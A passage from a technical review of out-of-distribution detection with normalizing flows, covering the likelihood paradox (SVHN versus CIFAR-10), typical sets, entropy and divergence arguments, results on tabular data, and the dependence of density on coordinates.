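| λ = 1/d | 10.27% | 5.25 | 0.54% | 0.688 | 0.546 |
| Labels only | 8.72% | 17.27 | 0.81% | 0.613 | 0.544 |
| Ordinary residual network | 6.51% | – | 0.76% | – | – |

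The intermediate weight restored classification performance and gave the best calibration of the group. Its largest gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 3.25%, compared with 29.29% for the residual network. But the average AUROC for detection fell as the weight on the labels increased. The ImageNet results matter most in practice, because those photographs resemble CIFAR-10 in style but differ in content. Every version performed close to chance on them, so joint training with labels did not make the density sensitive to image content.

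### Newer flows that generate and classify

Much stronger flows are still weak classifiers. In *Flowing Backwards*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) used TarFlow to classify ImageNet photographs at 64 × 64 pixels. They start from an even blend of the labels, compute how the likelihood would change if each label gained weight, and choose the label with the steepest increase. This takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas comparing the likelihoods under all 1,000 labels would take 1,000 passes. Accuracy was 39.97%, and it rose to 57.02% when they also trained the flow's internal features to match those of a pretrained vision model. In a version that works on compressed images, longer training without this feature matching improved the generated images but reduced accuracy from 45.97% to 40.22%, as one would expect if the labels have little effect on the likelihood.

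Another line of work drops the likelihood from training. *Symmetrical Flow Matching* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) trains a continuous flow that turns noise into an image while turning the image's label into noise. Running the flow backwards from an image recovers the label. *MedSymmFlow* (2025) adapts the method to medical images and obtains a diagnosis and an uncertainty estimate from the same pass. *Joint Flow Matching* (McAlister and Szymanski, 2026) shows that, under a mild assumption, the two directions follow from one joint distribution, so the generator and the classifier agree under Bayes' rule.

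On CIFAR-10, McAlister and Szymanski reached 90.7% accuracy, about the same as the residual hybrid model of 2019. To measure confidence, they run each image backwards ten times with different label noise and count how often the most frequent label comes up. This estimate differed from the actual accuracy by 5.8 percentage points on average. They did not test unfamiliar images. Agreement between generator and classifier would not be enough to detect such images, because the joint distribution that both use may not give them a low density.

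Researchers can also use flow-based classifiers to measure how far another classifier's predictions are from the best possible ones, a task that doesn't involve unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) trains one flow for each label, freezes them, and uses them to define an artificial distribution of images. Bayes' rule then gives the exact probability of every label for any image from that distribution, which researchers can compare with the other classifier's predictions.

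## Unfamiliar images that receive higher likelihoods

Bishop's rule only works if unfamiliar inputs have low densities. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this in 2018 by training the coupling flow Glow on one collection of images and then computing likelihoods for another. Their Glow was small enough for a single graphics processor, but it modelled CIFAR-10 nearly as well as the original, with 3.46 bits per dimension against 3.35. Lower scores mean higher likelihoods:

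| Training collection | Its training images | Its test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, digits) |

In both cases the unfamiliar images scored more than one bit per dimension better than the familiar test images. For CIFAR-10, the gap of 1.075 bits means the flow gives a typical house number a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as high as that of a typical photograph. A Glow trained on SVHN itself scored 2.057 bits per dimension on house numbers, only 0.33 bits better than the flow trained on CIFAR-10.

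The whole histogram for SVHN lies at higher likelihoods than the one for CIFAR-10, so a few extreme images do not explain the averages. Overfitting does not explain them either, because the flow scored CIFAR-10's test images only 0.078 bits worse than its training images and scored SVHN better than both. Researchers now use the term "likelihood paradox" for the finding that a density model can give OOD data higher likelihoods than its training data.

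### How widely the reversal occurs

Nalisnick and colleagues found more pairs of datasets in which the unfamiliar images received higher likelihoods. A Glow model trained on CelebA assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CelebA's faces. One trained on ImageNet, the most varied of the collections, assigned much higher likelihoods to SVHN than to ImageNet, and modestly higher ones to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Real NVP, the other common coupling flow, behaved the same way.

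The effect depends on the flow's training dataset. A Glow model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods than SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gave FashionMNIST lower likelihoods than MNIST, as Bishop's rule requires.

Two other kinds of density model, the PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder (VAE), had the same problem. A PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the predicted probabilities. A VAE generates images from a latent code. Both assigned higher likelihoods to MNIST than to FashionMNIST, and to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, even though neither needs an invertible network or a log-determinant.

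Single-colour images received the highest likelihoods. A grey image scored 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 flow, and a black one scored 0.339 under the FashionMNIST flow. Random pixels received the lowest likelihoods, scoring 15.773 and 8.686 respectively. Both scores are worse than the 8 of a uniform density, so the flows assign noise a very low likelihood. A threshold on the likelihood would therefore reject noise but accept a single-colour image.

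Stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN received higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 at every stage. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained five Glow models from different starting weights and averaged their likelihoods, since similar ensembles had made classifiers less overconfident. The gap hardly changed. This was a weak test of ensembling, however, because the average of five densities is always at least a fifth of the largest, so a single flow with the reversal would probably have been enough to reverse the average too.

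### Latent position and volume

Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the two terms of the log-likelihood separately for the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The log-density of the latent vector was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as one would hope. But the log-determinant was clearly higher for SVHN, by enough to make SVHN's total log-likelihood higher too.

This made the log-determinant the most likely cause, so they built a Glow in which it could not affect the ranking. They removed the rescaling from its coupling layers and kept the shift, which leaves volume unchanged. They also kept Glow's learned mixing layers, whose effect on volume depends on their weights but not on the image. The log-determinant of this constant-volume Glow is therefore the same for every input.

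SVHN images still received higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10's training images. In this network the latent density alone produces the reversal, so the SVHN images are closer to the centre of the Gaussian, on average, than the CIFAR-10 images. In the architecture plotted earlier, the other term accounted for the difference, so those plots do not identify the underlying cause of the reversal.

The published code for Glow keeps every scale factor below 1, so its coupling layers can only shrink volume. Nalisnick and colleagues report that this partial limit on volume does not fix the problem either.

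### An explanation from the variance of pixels

Even a simple Gaussian model can assign unfamiliar data a higher average likelihood than its training data. Suppose the training data have mean 0 and variance 4, and a Gaussian fits them perfectly. Its log-density at x is −x²/8 plus a constant. The training data have an average x² of 4, so their average log-density is −0.5 plus the constant. Unfamiliar data with mean 0 and variance 1 average −0.125 plus the same constant, which is higher by 0.375 nats. Over 3,072 independent values, the difference would be 1,152 nats.

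If the narrow data are the training data instead, the log-density is −x²/2 plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, the narrow data average −0.5 and the wide data −2, so the unfamiliar data are less likely. The reversal therefore occurs only when the wide data are the training data, just as it occurs with CIFAR-10 and SVHN only when CIFAR-10 is the training set.

Nalisnick and colleagues extended this reasoning to flows with a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates log p(x) near a point x₀ by its value, slope and curvature there. Let p* be the training distribution and q the unfamiliar one. If both have their mean at x₀, the slope term averages to zero and the constant cancels, which leaves

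E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ tr(H (Σ_q − Σ_p*))

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x₀, and each Σ is a covariance matrix, with the variances of the pixel values on its diagonal. In the bell-curve example, H is −1/4 and the variances differ by 1 − 4 = −3, so the right-hand side is ½ × 0.75 = 0.375. This equals the exact answer because the log-density of a Gaussian is quadratic.

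For the constant-volume Glow, the log-determinant has no curvature, so only the latent Gaussian contributes. Nalisnick and colleagues also assume that the covariance matrices are diagonal, which means that only each pixel's own variance counts. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and variances summed over the 1,024 pixel positions, the three colour channels have variances of 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 in CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in SVHN. Inserting them gives an expected advantage for SVHN of

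(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

where σ² is the variance of the latent Gaussian and each α depends on the weights of the mixing layers for one channel. No square is negative, so the formula predicts that SVHN will have the higher likelihood whatever the weights are. In their words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

Other results fit this account. ImageNet has the largest variance of the colour collections, and the flow trained on it gave higher likelihoods to images from both CIFAR collections and SVHN than to ImageNet images. The likelihoods were highest for SVHN, which has the smallest variance. Nalisnick and colleagues also reduced the variance directly by moving pixel values towards middle grey, and the likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose. This is better evidence than the formula, because the objects in the pictures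 stayed the same. But greying an image also reduces the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of overall variance from that of local smoothness.

The derivation assumes that the two collections have equal means, which is a fair approximation, since each pixel's average value differs between them by less than 38 brightness levels out of 256. The Taylor expansion is more doubtful, because it is only accurate near the mean image, and a typical CIFAR-10 pixel differs from its mean by about a quarter of the full brightness range. The derivation also assumes diagonal covariances, which is clearly wrong for photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

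The claim that the result holds for any weights is also too strong, because the derivation leaves out the curvature that the shifts add. Consider a flow that maps (a, b) to (a, b − 2a²), which preserves area because it only shifts b. If the flow fits its training data perfectly, the data lie around a parabola and have mean (0, 2). The flow maps that point to the latent vector (0, 2), whose log-density is −2 plus a constant, while the training data average −1 plus the same constant. Unfamiliar data packed tightly around the mean would therefore have a lower average log-density than the training data, despite their smaller variance.

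The formula also does not cover models whose volume term varies with the input, such as the ordinary Glow and residual flows, or models without a volume term, such as PixelCNNs and VAEs. It compares averages, so it does not predict how the likelihoods of individual images overlap. Nalisnick and colleagues themselves call the approximation crude. It gives a plausible reason for the direction of the reversal, but it cannot predict when a new model will fail.

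### Residual flows reverse the same pairs

Residual flows have two properties that might have protected them. Each block can expand volume only by a limited amount, and their inverses stay stable on unfamiliar images, where Glow's often fail. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested a Residual Flow on ten pairs of collections, using the negative log-likelihood as the OOD score without any correction. They repeated the test with Glow. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the unfamiliar images tend to have the higher likelihoods:

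| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Residual Flow | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.081 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.094 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.129 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.514 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.741 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.736 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.991 |
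| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.999 |

After training on CIFAR-10, the Residual Flow gave the house number a higher likelihood than the photograph in 97.4% of image pairs. It did worse than Glow on all three reversed dataset pairs. Random error in the estimated log-determinants cannot explain these results, because it would move the AUROC towards 0.5. The limit on the blocks makes the network invertible and stable, but the likelihood still does not measure familiarity.

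Rejecting images with high likelihoods instead of low ones would work where the AUROC is near zero, since such a value is as informative as one near 1. With SVHN as the familiar collection, however, this reversed rule would have an AUROC of 0.003 against CIFAR-10. A user who does not know what kind of unfamiliar image to expect therefore cannot choose the right rule in advance. Neither rule would separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA well, because their likelihoods overlap heavily.

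Surprisingly, neither flow gave MNIST images higher likelihoods than FashionMNIST images, whereas the Glow of Nalisnick and colleagues did. Kim and Yoon enlarged these images from 28 × 28 to 32 × 32 pixels and copied the grey values into three colour channels. Either change, or the different training settings, could have altered the likelihoods, so this reversal seems to depend on the set-up. The reversal for CIFAR-10 and SVHN has been more consistent, with AUROCs for Glow of 0.06 to 0.08 in three separate studies.

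Another experiment by Kim and Yoon shows how little the content of an image affects its score. They added Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC rose steadily as the noise got stronger and came close to 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is about 2.5 of the 256 levels, far too little to hide a digit. Kim and Yoon explain the change in terms of entropy, roughly a measure of how spread out a distribution is.

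### A flaw in the SVHN test set

SVHN appears in most of these comparisons, but its official split is flawed because the training and test images are distributed differently. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, compared random sets of 10,000 images using the Fréchet inception distance. Two sets from the training split were 3.3 apart, but a training set and a test set were 16.7 apart. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2.

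A diffusion model and a VAE trained on SVHN both gave its test images clearly higher likelihoods than its training images, whereas models usually score slightly better on the images they were trained on. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the test split covers the same range of images but has a larger share of easy ones. The difference hardly affects classifiers, which may be why it went undetected for so long. When the researchers pooled all the images and split them again at random, the mismatch disappeared.

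Nalisnick and colleagues scored SVHN's easy test images, so a representative sample of house numbers would probably have done somewhat worse than 2.389 bits per dimension. When SVHN is the familiar collection, these images also make detection look better. But the test set's flaw cannot explain the paradox, because the flows also assigned higher likelihoods to digits than to clothing, to CIFAR photographs than to ImageNet's, and to blank images than to everything else.

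### A weak signal in speech

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, looked for the paradox in F5-TTS, a continuous text-to-speech flow trained on about 100,000 hours of recordings. The unfamiliar inputs were mispronounced speech sounds from 5,180 recordings of 78 American children aged 6 to 11, in which human listeners had marked the errors. For each sound, the researchers ran the flow backwards from speech to noise and computed a likelihood for that segment alone, with the rest of the recording as context.

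The likelihood separated correct from incorrect sounds with an AUROC of 0.641. Comparing the likelihoods under two conditions raised this to 0.668. A measure of how straight the flow's path was reached 0.738 with the same kind of comparison, and a method based on speech recognition reached 0.915.

Cao and colleagues conclude that continuous flows are susceptible to the likelihood paradox, but their only direct example is the vowel in one recording of "cat". The mispronounced vowel had a higher likelihood than the correct one, and only pure noise was easy to distinguish. Over the whole dataset, the AUROC was above 0.5, so correct sounds had the higher likelihood more often than not. The likelihood was a weak signal in this task, but not a reversed one. The task is harder than telling house numbers from photographs because a mispronounced vowel is still ordinary speech in most respects.

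### Tables of data, where reversals are rare

Bishop's rule succeeded on inputs of 16 measurements each, and recent evidence suggests that it still suits this type of data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested the likelihood on all 47 tables in the ADBench collection, where each row describes one case and some rows are anomalies. They trained a flow called NICE on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. NICE's coupling layers only shift their input, so its volume term is the same for every input, as in the constant-volume Glow.

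The flow's average AUROC was 0.858, the highest of 14 methods, and the next best was 0.836. Its AUROC was below 0.6 on only five tables and below 0.5 on only one, a yeast dataset, where it was 0.465. For each method, the researchers chose the setting with the highest average AUROC on these same tables, so all the figures are probably somewhat too high.

Kim and colleagues do not count even the yeast table as a case of the paradox. Their definition requires that most other methods beat the flow and that the smallest winning margin exceed a threshold. On the yeast table, 8 of the 13 other methods also scored below 0.5, and the smallest winning margin was 0.0002. The definition helps distinguish a failure of the likelihood from a dataset that is hard for every method, but a single method that beats the flow by a tiny margin can disqualify a table. The count of one reversal in 47 does not depend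 on the definition and is stronger evidence.

One of their explanations is that tables have fewer dimensions. Most ADBench tables have fewer than 100 features, compared with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. They extend the bell-curve argument to data whose means differ. Suppose the familiar data have mean μ_P and variance σ_P² in each of d features, and the unfamiliar data have μ_Q and σ_Q². A perfectly fitted Gaussian then gives the unfamiliar data the higher average log-likelihood if

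‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² < d (σ_P² − σ_Q²)

The left side reflects the unfamiliar data's distance from the centre, which lowers their likelihood. Their greater concentration raises it, by an amount given by the right side. With variances of 4 and 1 and a squared distance of 100 between the means, the ranking does not reverse for 8 features, because the right side is only 8 × 3 = 24. For 3,072 features, the right side is 9,216 and the ranking reverses. This example keeps the distance between the means fixed. If the means instead differ by the same amount in every feature, both sides grow in proportion to d, so the number of features does not determine whether the ranking reverses.

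To test the effect of dimension, Kim and colleagues compressed images to fewer numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for components that vary independently. They then trained Real NVP on the compressed images:

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | AUROC, 1,024 numbers | AUROC, 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.862 |
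| SVHN | CelebA | 0.998 | 0.948 |

With fewer dimensions, every AUROC moved towards 0.5, whether it started above or below. More dimensions therefore seem to amplify an existing ranking, whether it is correct or reversed. But the number of dimensions cannot be the whole explanation. The first two pairs were still reversed at 30 numbers per image, which is no more than many tables have, and the flow reached an AUROC of 0.875 on the largest table in ADBench, which has 1,555 features.

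Kim and colleagues also point to correlation. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, whereas the columns of a table may hold an age, a price and a category. They estimated the number of independent directions in which each dataset varies. One estimate for CIFAR-10 was 11, or 0.4% of its 3,072 dimensions, and none of the four image collections exceeded 2%. For four example tables, the share was between 39% and 81%. This difference fits the results, but images and tables also differ in many other ways.

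Likelihoods can also fail to detect unfamiliar data with many dimensions even when its variance matches that of the training data. In a synthetic test, Kim and colleagues trained flows on one Gaussian and used another with a different mean as the unfamiliar data. A perfect model would give the unfamiliar data lower likelihoods on average, but the AUROC generally fell towards 0.5 as the number of dimensions grew into the thousands. The problem disappeared when they replaced the flow's ReLU-like activation with tanh, so at least part of it came from the network rather than the data.

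The good results may not extend to all tabular data. Kim and colleagues left out genetic datasets, which can have tens of thousands of strongly correlated columns and so are more like images. But the flow did well on features that pretrained networks had extracted from images and text, beating the other deep methods on nine of ten such datasets. A density model can therefore work on images if it receives suitable features instead of raw pixels.

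### A filter for network traffic, tested on images

Some developers still propose Bishop's rule for security. *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) is designed to protect classifiers that detect intrusions in energy networks. An attacker can copy such a classifier by sending it many artificial queries and training a substitute on the answers. FlowGuard trains a continuous flow on legitimate inputs and blocks any query whose likelihood falls below a threshold, which it sets near the lower end of the likelihoods of held-out legitimate queries.

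Schwarzer and colleagues know of the paradox and say that developers must check, for each type of data, whether unfamiliar inputs receive higher or lower likelihoods. Their own check used images rather than network traffic. They trained the flow on CIFAR-10 and tested it with 200 ordinary photographs and 200 artificial images from each of two attack programs. The AUROC was 0.92 for one program and 1.00 for the other. At the chosen threshold, the filter blocked at least 96.5% of the attack images, but it also blocked 17% of the ordinary photographs.

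These results do not show that the rule works for network traffic. They are also compatible with the paradox, because a flow can reject the output of an attack program and still accept an image of a house number or a blank image. The test included neither of these.

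## What a density value says about whether an input is familiar

The reversed rankings could come from badly fitted models or from Bishop's rule itself. One way to separate these causes is to assume a perfect model, whose density equals that of the training distribution everywhere, and ask whether the rule would then work. The rule assumes that a high density means the training data contain much that resembles the input, and that familiar inputs have high densities. Both premises remain in question even with a perfect model.

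### Density and probability

A region's probability is its average density multiplied by its volume, and in high dimensions volumes differ so much that samples may hardly ever come from the densest region. For example, the usual base distribution of a flow for CIFAR-10 is a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions. Its log-density at x is −‖x‖²/2 plus a constant, so it is highest at the centre. But a sample's squared length ‖x‖² is a sum of 3,072 squares that each average 1, so it averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of only 78. Nearly all samples therefore lie about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 from the centre, give or take 2, and their log-density is on average about 1,536 nats lower than the centre's.

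Samples fall far from the centre because there is so little volume near it. A thin shell at half the usual distance of 55.4 has a density about 10⁵⁰⁰ times as high as an equally thin shell at the full distance, but its volume is about 10⁹²⁴ times smaller.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, yet samples never resemble it. They suspect trained image models behave the same way. A flow trained on clothing gave a black image the highest likelihood of any input tested, but nobody has seen it generate one.

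Information theory has a name for the region where samples do fall, the typical set. Its definition uses the entropy H, which is the average of −log p(x) over samples from p. For a single input, the typical set contains every x with

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

where ε is a chosen tolerance. For the standard Gaussian, this becomes ½ |‖x‖² − d| ≤ ε. With ε = 100 nats and d = 3,072, the typical set is the shell between distances 53.6 and 57.2, which contains about 99% of samples. The idea led to tests that flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones.

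The general definition averages −log p over a sequence of N independent inputs, and a theorem guarantees that nearly every long sequence is typical. For a single image, the 3,072 values are treated as the sequence, but neighbouring pixels are far from independent. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, know of such guarantees only for special families of distributions that do not describe natural images. Without a guarantee, the typical set can be empty. For instance, if half the images in a collection had a −log p of 1,000 nats and the other half 3,000, the entropy would be 2,000 nats, and a typical set of images within 100 nats of it would contain nothing.

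An input can have high density even if few training examples are similar to it. The densest point of a high-dimensional Gaussian is its centre, and no samples lie near it. Familiar inputs do have high density in a weak sense. The log-densities of samples lie in a narrow band, so a threshold just below that band accepts nearly all of them. But it also accepts every input with a log-density above the band, including the centre.

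*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) explains that the region above a density threshold is the smallest one, by volume, that contains a given share of the probability. For the Gaussian, this region is a solid ball. The inner ball of radius 53.6 contains almost no samples and only about 10⁻⁸⁷ of the volume of a ball of radius 57.2. Neither volume nor probability therefore gives much reason to call the centre familiar or unfamiliar.

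Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, make a similar objection to the typical set. Their example is a long series of biased coin tosses, each with a 75% chance of heads. With 100 tosses, the most probable outcome is all heads, which is about 850 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 75 heads, yet the typical set excludes it. Replacing one of the typical sequences with all heads would give a set of the same size with slightly higher probability. Small size and high probability therefore do not justify treating all heads as the anomaly. If all heads looks suspicious, that is mainly because it has an obvious alternative explanation, such as a two-headed coin.

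### How entropy can reverse a ranking

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the reversal with an identity that holds for any model. Let P be the training distribution, Q another distribution with density q, and m the model's density. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the logarithm gives

E_Q[log m(x)] = E_Q[log q(x)] − E_Q[log (q(x)/m(x))] = −H(Q) − KL(Q, m)

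where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The same steps work for P, and subtracting one result from the other gives

E_P[log m(x)] − E_Q[log m(x)] = KL(Q, m) − KL(P, m) + H(Q) − H(P)

Bishop's rule requires the left side to be positive. The first term on the right helps, since it grows as the model fits Q worse. A perfect model makes the second term zero, but the last two terms depend only on how spread out the two distributions are, so improving the model cannot change them. If the entropy of P exceeds that of Q by more than KL(Q, P), a perfect model gives the unfamiliar data from Q the higher average log-likelihood.

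For example, let P be the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and let Q be the same distribution shrunk towards the centre by a factor of 0.8. The terms for a perfect model are:

- KL(Q, P) = (3,072/2) × (0.64 − 1 − ln 0.64) ≈ 132.5 nats
- H(Q) − H(P) = 3,072 × ln 0.8 ≈ −685.5 nats

The two terms add up to −553, so samples from Q score about 553 nats higher than samples from P. The difference between Q and P lowers Q's score by 132.5 nats, but the entropy difference raises it by about five times as much.

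In this example, the difference between the averages also holds for nearly all pairs of individual samples. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show this with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random number strays far from its mean. The difference between the log-likelihoods of a sample from Q and a sample from P has a mean of 553 and a variance of 2,165, so the chance that the sample from P has the higher log-likelihood is at most 2,165/553², or 0.7%. The AUROC would therefore be below 0.01 even with a perfect model. Samples from Q lie about 44.3 from the centre, well inside the shell that contains the samples from P, so a score based on distance from the centre could separate the two almost perfectly.

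Entropy's share of the reversal is harder to determine for images, because nobody can compute the entropy of a collection of photographs. A model's average negative log-likelihood gives only an upper limit on it, since the KL term is never negative. The Glow trained on SVHN provides such a limit for house numbers, and the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.33 bits per dimension worse on them. The CIFAR-10 flow's KL term for house numbers must therefore be at least that large, or about 700 nats per image, so the flow fits them poorly despite assigning them high likelihood.

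If photographs and house numbers had equal entropies, the flow would have to fit photographs, its own training data, 1.075 bits per dimension worse than it fits house numbers. That is hard to believe, though the upper limits do not rule it out. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the high likelihoods of single-colour images are also consistent with the entropy account, since such images vary very little.

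The reversal also occurs without a deep network. Wang and colleagues fitted a single multivariate Gaussian to the pixels of CIFAR-10 and obtained an AUROC of 0.02 against SVHN, about the same as the Residual Flow's 0.026. The AUROC was 0.03 with CelebA as the familiar collection and 0.00 with small ImageNet photographs. A Gaussian is a crude model of photographs, so these results do not show what a perfect model would do.

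The identity also explains why adding noise to house numbers corrected their ranking, since noise raises H(Q). Kim and Yoon proved a lower bound on the average gap between P and the noisy version of Q. For the two Gaussians and a perfect model, the bound is (3,072/2) × ln(0.64 + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The bound is positive when σ exceeds 0.6, because noisy Q has the same distribution as P at σ = 0.6 and is more spread out than P above that.

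Entropy and divergence can also cancel each other. Suppose Q keeps its standard deviation of 0.8 but has a mean of 0.6 in every coordinate. KL(Q, P) then rises to 685.5 nats, which equals the entropy difference, so samples from Q and P have the same average log-likelihood under P. About 99% of samples from Q now fall in the typical set of P, and a typicality test would miss them. The mean of a sample's 3,072 coordinates would still separate the two distributions almost perfectly, because it is about 0.6 under Q and about 0 under P, with a standard deviation below 0.02 in both cases. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem warn of such cases, because the typical set depends on the entropy of the training data but not on that of the incoming data.

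Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, conclude more generally from the Gaussian that what counts as typical depends on which feature of the data someone chooses to measure. The centre's length is highly atypical, but the average of its coordinates is perfectly typical.

### The same data in different coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that even in one dimension, an input's density depends on the coordinates used to describe it. An image file is only one way to describe a scene, and any invertible recoding keeps all the information, so a perfect classifier would give the same label after recoding. Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, an anomaly detector's verdict should likewise not depend on the choice of coordinates.

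Densities do not meet this standard, because the change-of-variables formula divides them by the local stretch. Suppose x follows a standard Gaussian, and someone records y = eˣ instead, as one might record a quantity rather than its logarithm. The density of y is the density of x divided by eˣ:

| x | Density of x | y = eˣ | Density of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.66 |

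The first point is denser in one set of coordinates and the second is denser in the other, though the data are the same.

Another change of coordinates removes the ranking. Suppose x follows a standard Gaussian, and let u be the probability that a draw from it falls at or below x. The point x = 0, which is 90 times as dense as x = 3, moves to u = 0.5, while x = 3 moves to u = 0.9987. Since u is uniform between 0 and 1, every point now has density 1. A test based on the typical set can't distinguish between points either, because −log p equals the entropy, zero, at every point. In several dimensions, the map with a triangular Jacobian that spreads the data evenly over a unit cube has the same effect.

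Le Lan and Dinh prove that changing coordinates can make density rank inputs in almost any order. They start with a continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, replace the last coordinate with the integral of p/s along it, and leave the other coordinates unchanged. This stretches space at x by a factor of p(x)/s(x), so the new density is the original density p(x) divided by that factor, which equals the chosen score s(x).

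Le Lan and Dinh show that fixing the distribution in advance, as a flow does when it maps its data to a standard Gaussian, does not prevent this in two or more dimensions. Given any two points, there is an invertible map that exchanges their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The map first transforms a region around both points so that the data are uniform there. It then rotates the inner part by half a turn about the midpoint, with the rotation fading to nothing towards the edge, and finally undoes the first transformation. The rotation preserves volume, so the data stay uniform while the two points swap places.

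A Gaussian latent distribution therefore does not make an input's position in latent space a reliable measure of familiarity. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) makes the related point that the latent vector's distance from the origin measures typicality only if the flow preserves volume.

Ordinary changes of format can matter as much as these artificial ones. Image files usually store roughly the square root of light intensity. On a scale from 0 to 1, converting a stored value b to intensity squares it, which divides the density by 2b for each value. For images with 3,072 values, the conversion raises the log-density of a dark image with b = 0.25 throughout by 3,072 × ln 3, or about 3,375 nats, relative to a bright one with b = 0.75 throughout. This is larger than the average gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under Glow, which was about 2,290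 nats. Whether the conversion would change the ranking of two collections depends on how much they differ in brightness.

Le Lan and Dinh conclude that even a perfect density model cannot guarantee anomaly detection. Density can still work, but when it does, its success depends partly on the coordinates, which someone chose for reasons other than detecting anomalies.

### Replies to the coordinate argument

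The objection that density depends on the choice of coordinates is much weaker for images in a fixed file format. Pixel coordinates are not arbitrary or chosen to mislead a density model, and Le Lan and Dinh concede that the maps they use to change coordinates are rare in practice. Pixel values are also whole numbers, so each image file has a probability as well as a density, and re-encoding the files one-to-one does not change that probability. Flows trained with added noise approximate it.

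Probabilities do not depend on coordinates, but they do depend on how finely the format distinguishes one input from another, which someone had to choose. Le Lan and Dinh give an example with single pixels. About one pixel in 1,000 is white, one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, and the rest are spread evenly over 1,000 nearly black colours. Most viewers would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, but each near-black colour is about as rare as white, so a perfect density model flags only the dark grey. If the format had one code for all the near-black colours, white would be 1,000 times rarer than black.

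A stronger reply is to accept that density is always relative to a reference measure, usually volume, and to state which one is used. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) defines both the density and the size of a region relative to ordinary volume, and *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (2024) names a reference measure as part of the problem. Once a reference is chosen, the question "is x in the smallest region that holds 95% of the data?" has the same answer in every coordinate system, as long as the reference is transformed along with the data. Rankings change only when someone recodes the data and then uses volume in the new coordinates as the reference.

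If the reference is a probability distribution with density n(x), the density relative to it is p(x)/n(x). A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Le Lan and Dinh recommend such ratios because they don't depend on the coordinates and make the assumptions explicit. Bishop's rule is the special case in which n(x) is constant.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this special case to defend using density to detect unfamiliar inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, ranking inputs by n(x)/p(x) catches the largest possible share of unfamiliar inputs at any given rate of false alarms. If n(x) is constant, this ranking is the same as ranking by low density, so Bishop's rule has the highest possible AUROC.

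Images drawn uniformly from pixel space are random noise. Flows give noise very low likelihoods, so Bishop's rule succeeds in the case for which it is optimal. For the shrunken Gaussian, n(x)/p(x) is largest at the centre, where p is also highest, so the best possible detector ranks inputs in the opposite order to Bishop's rule.

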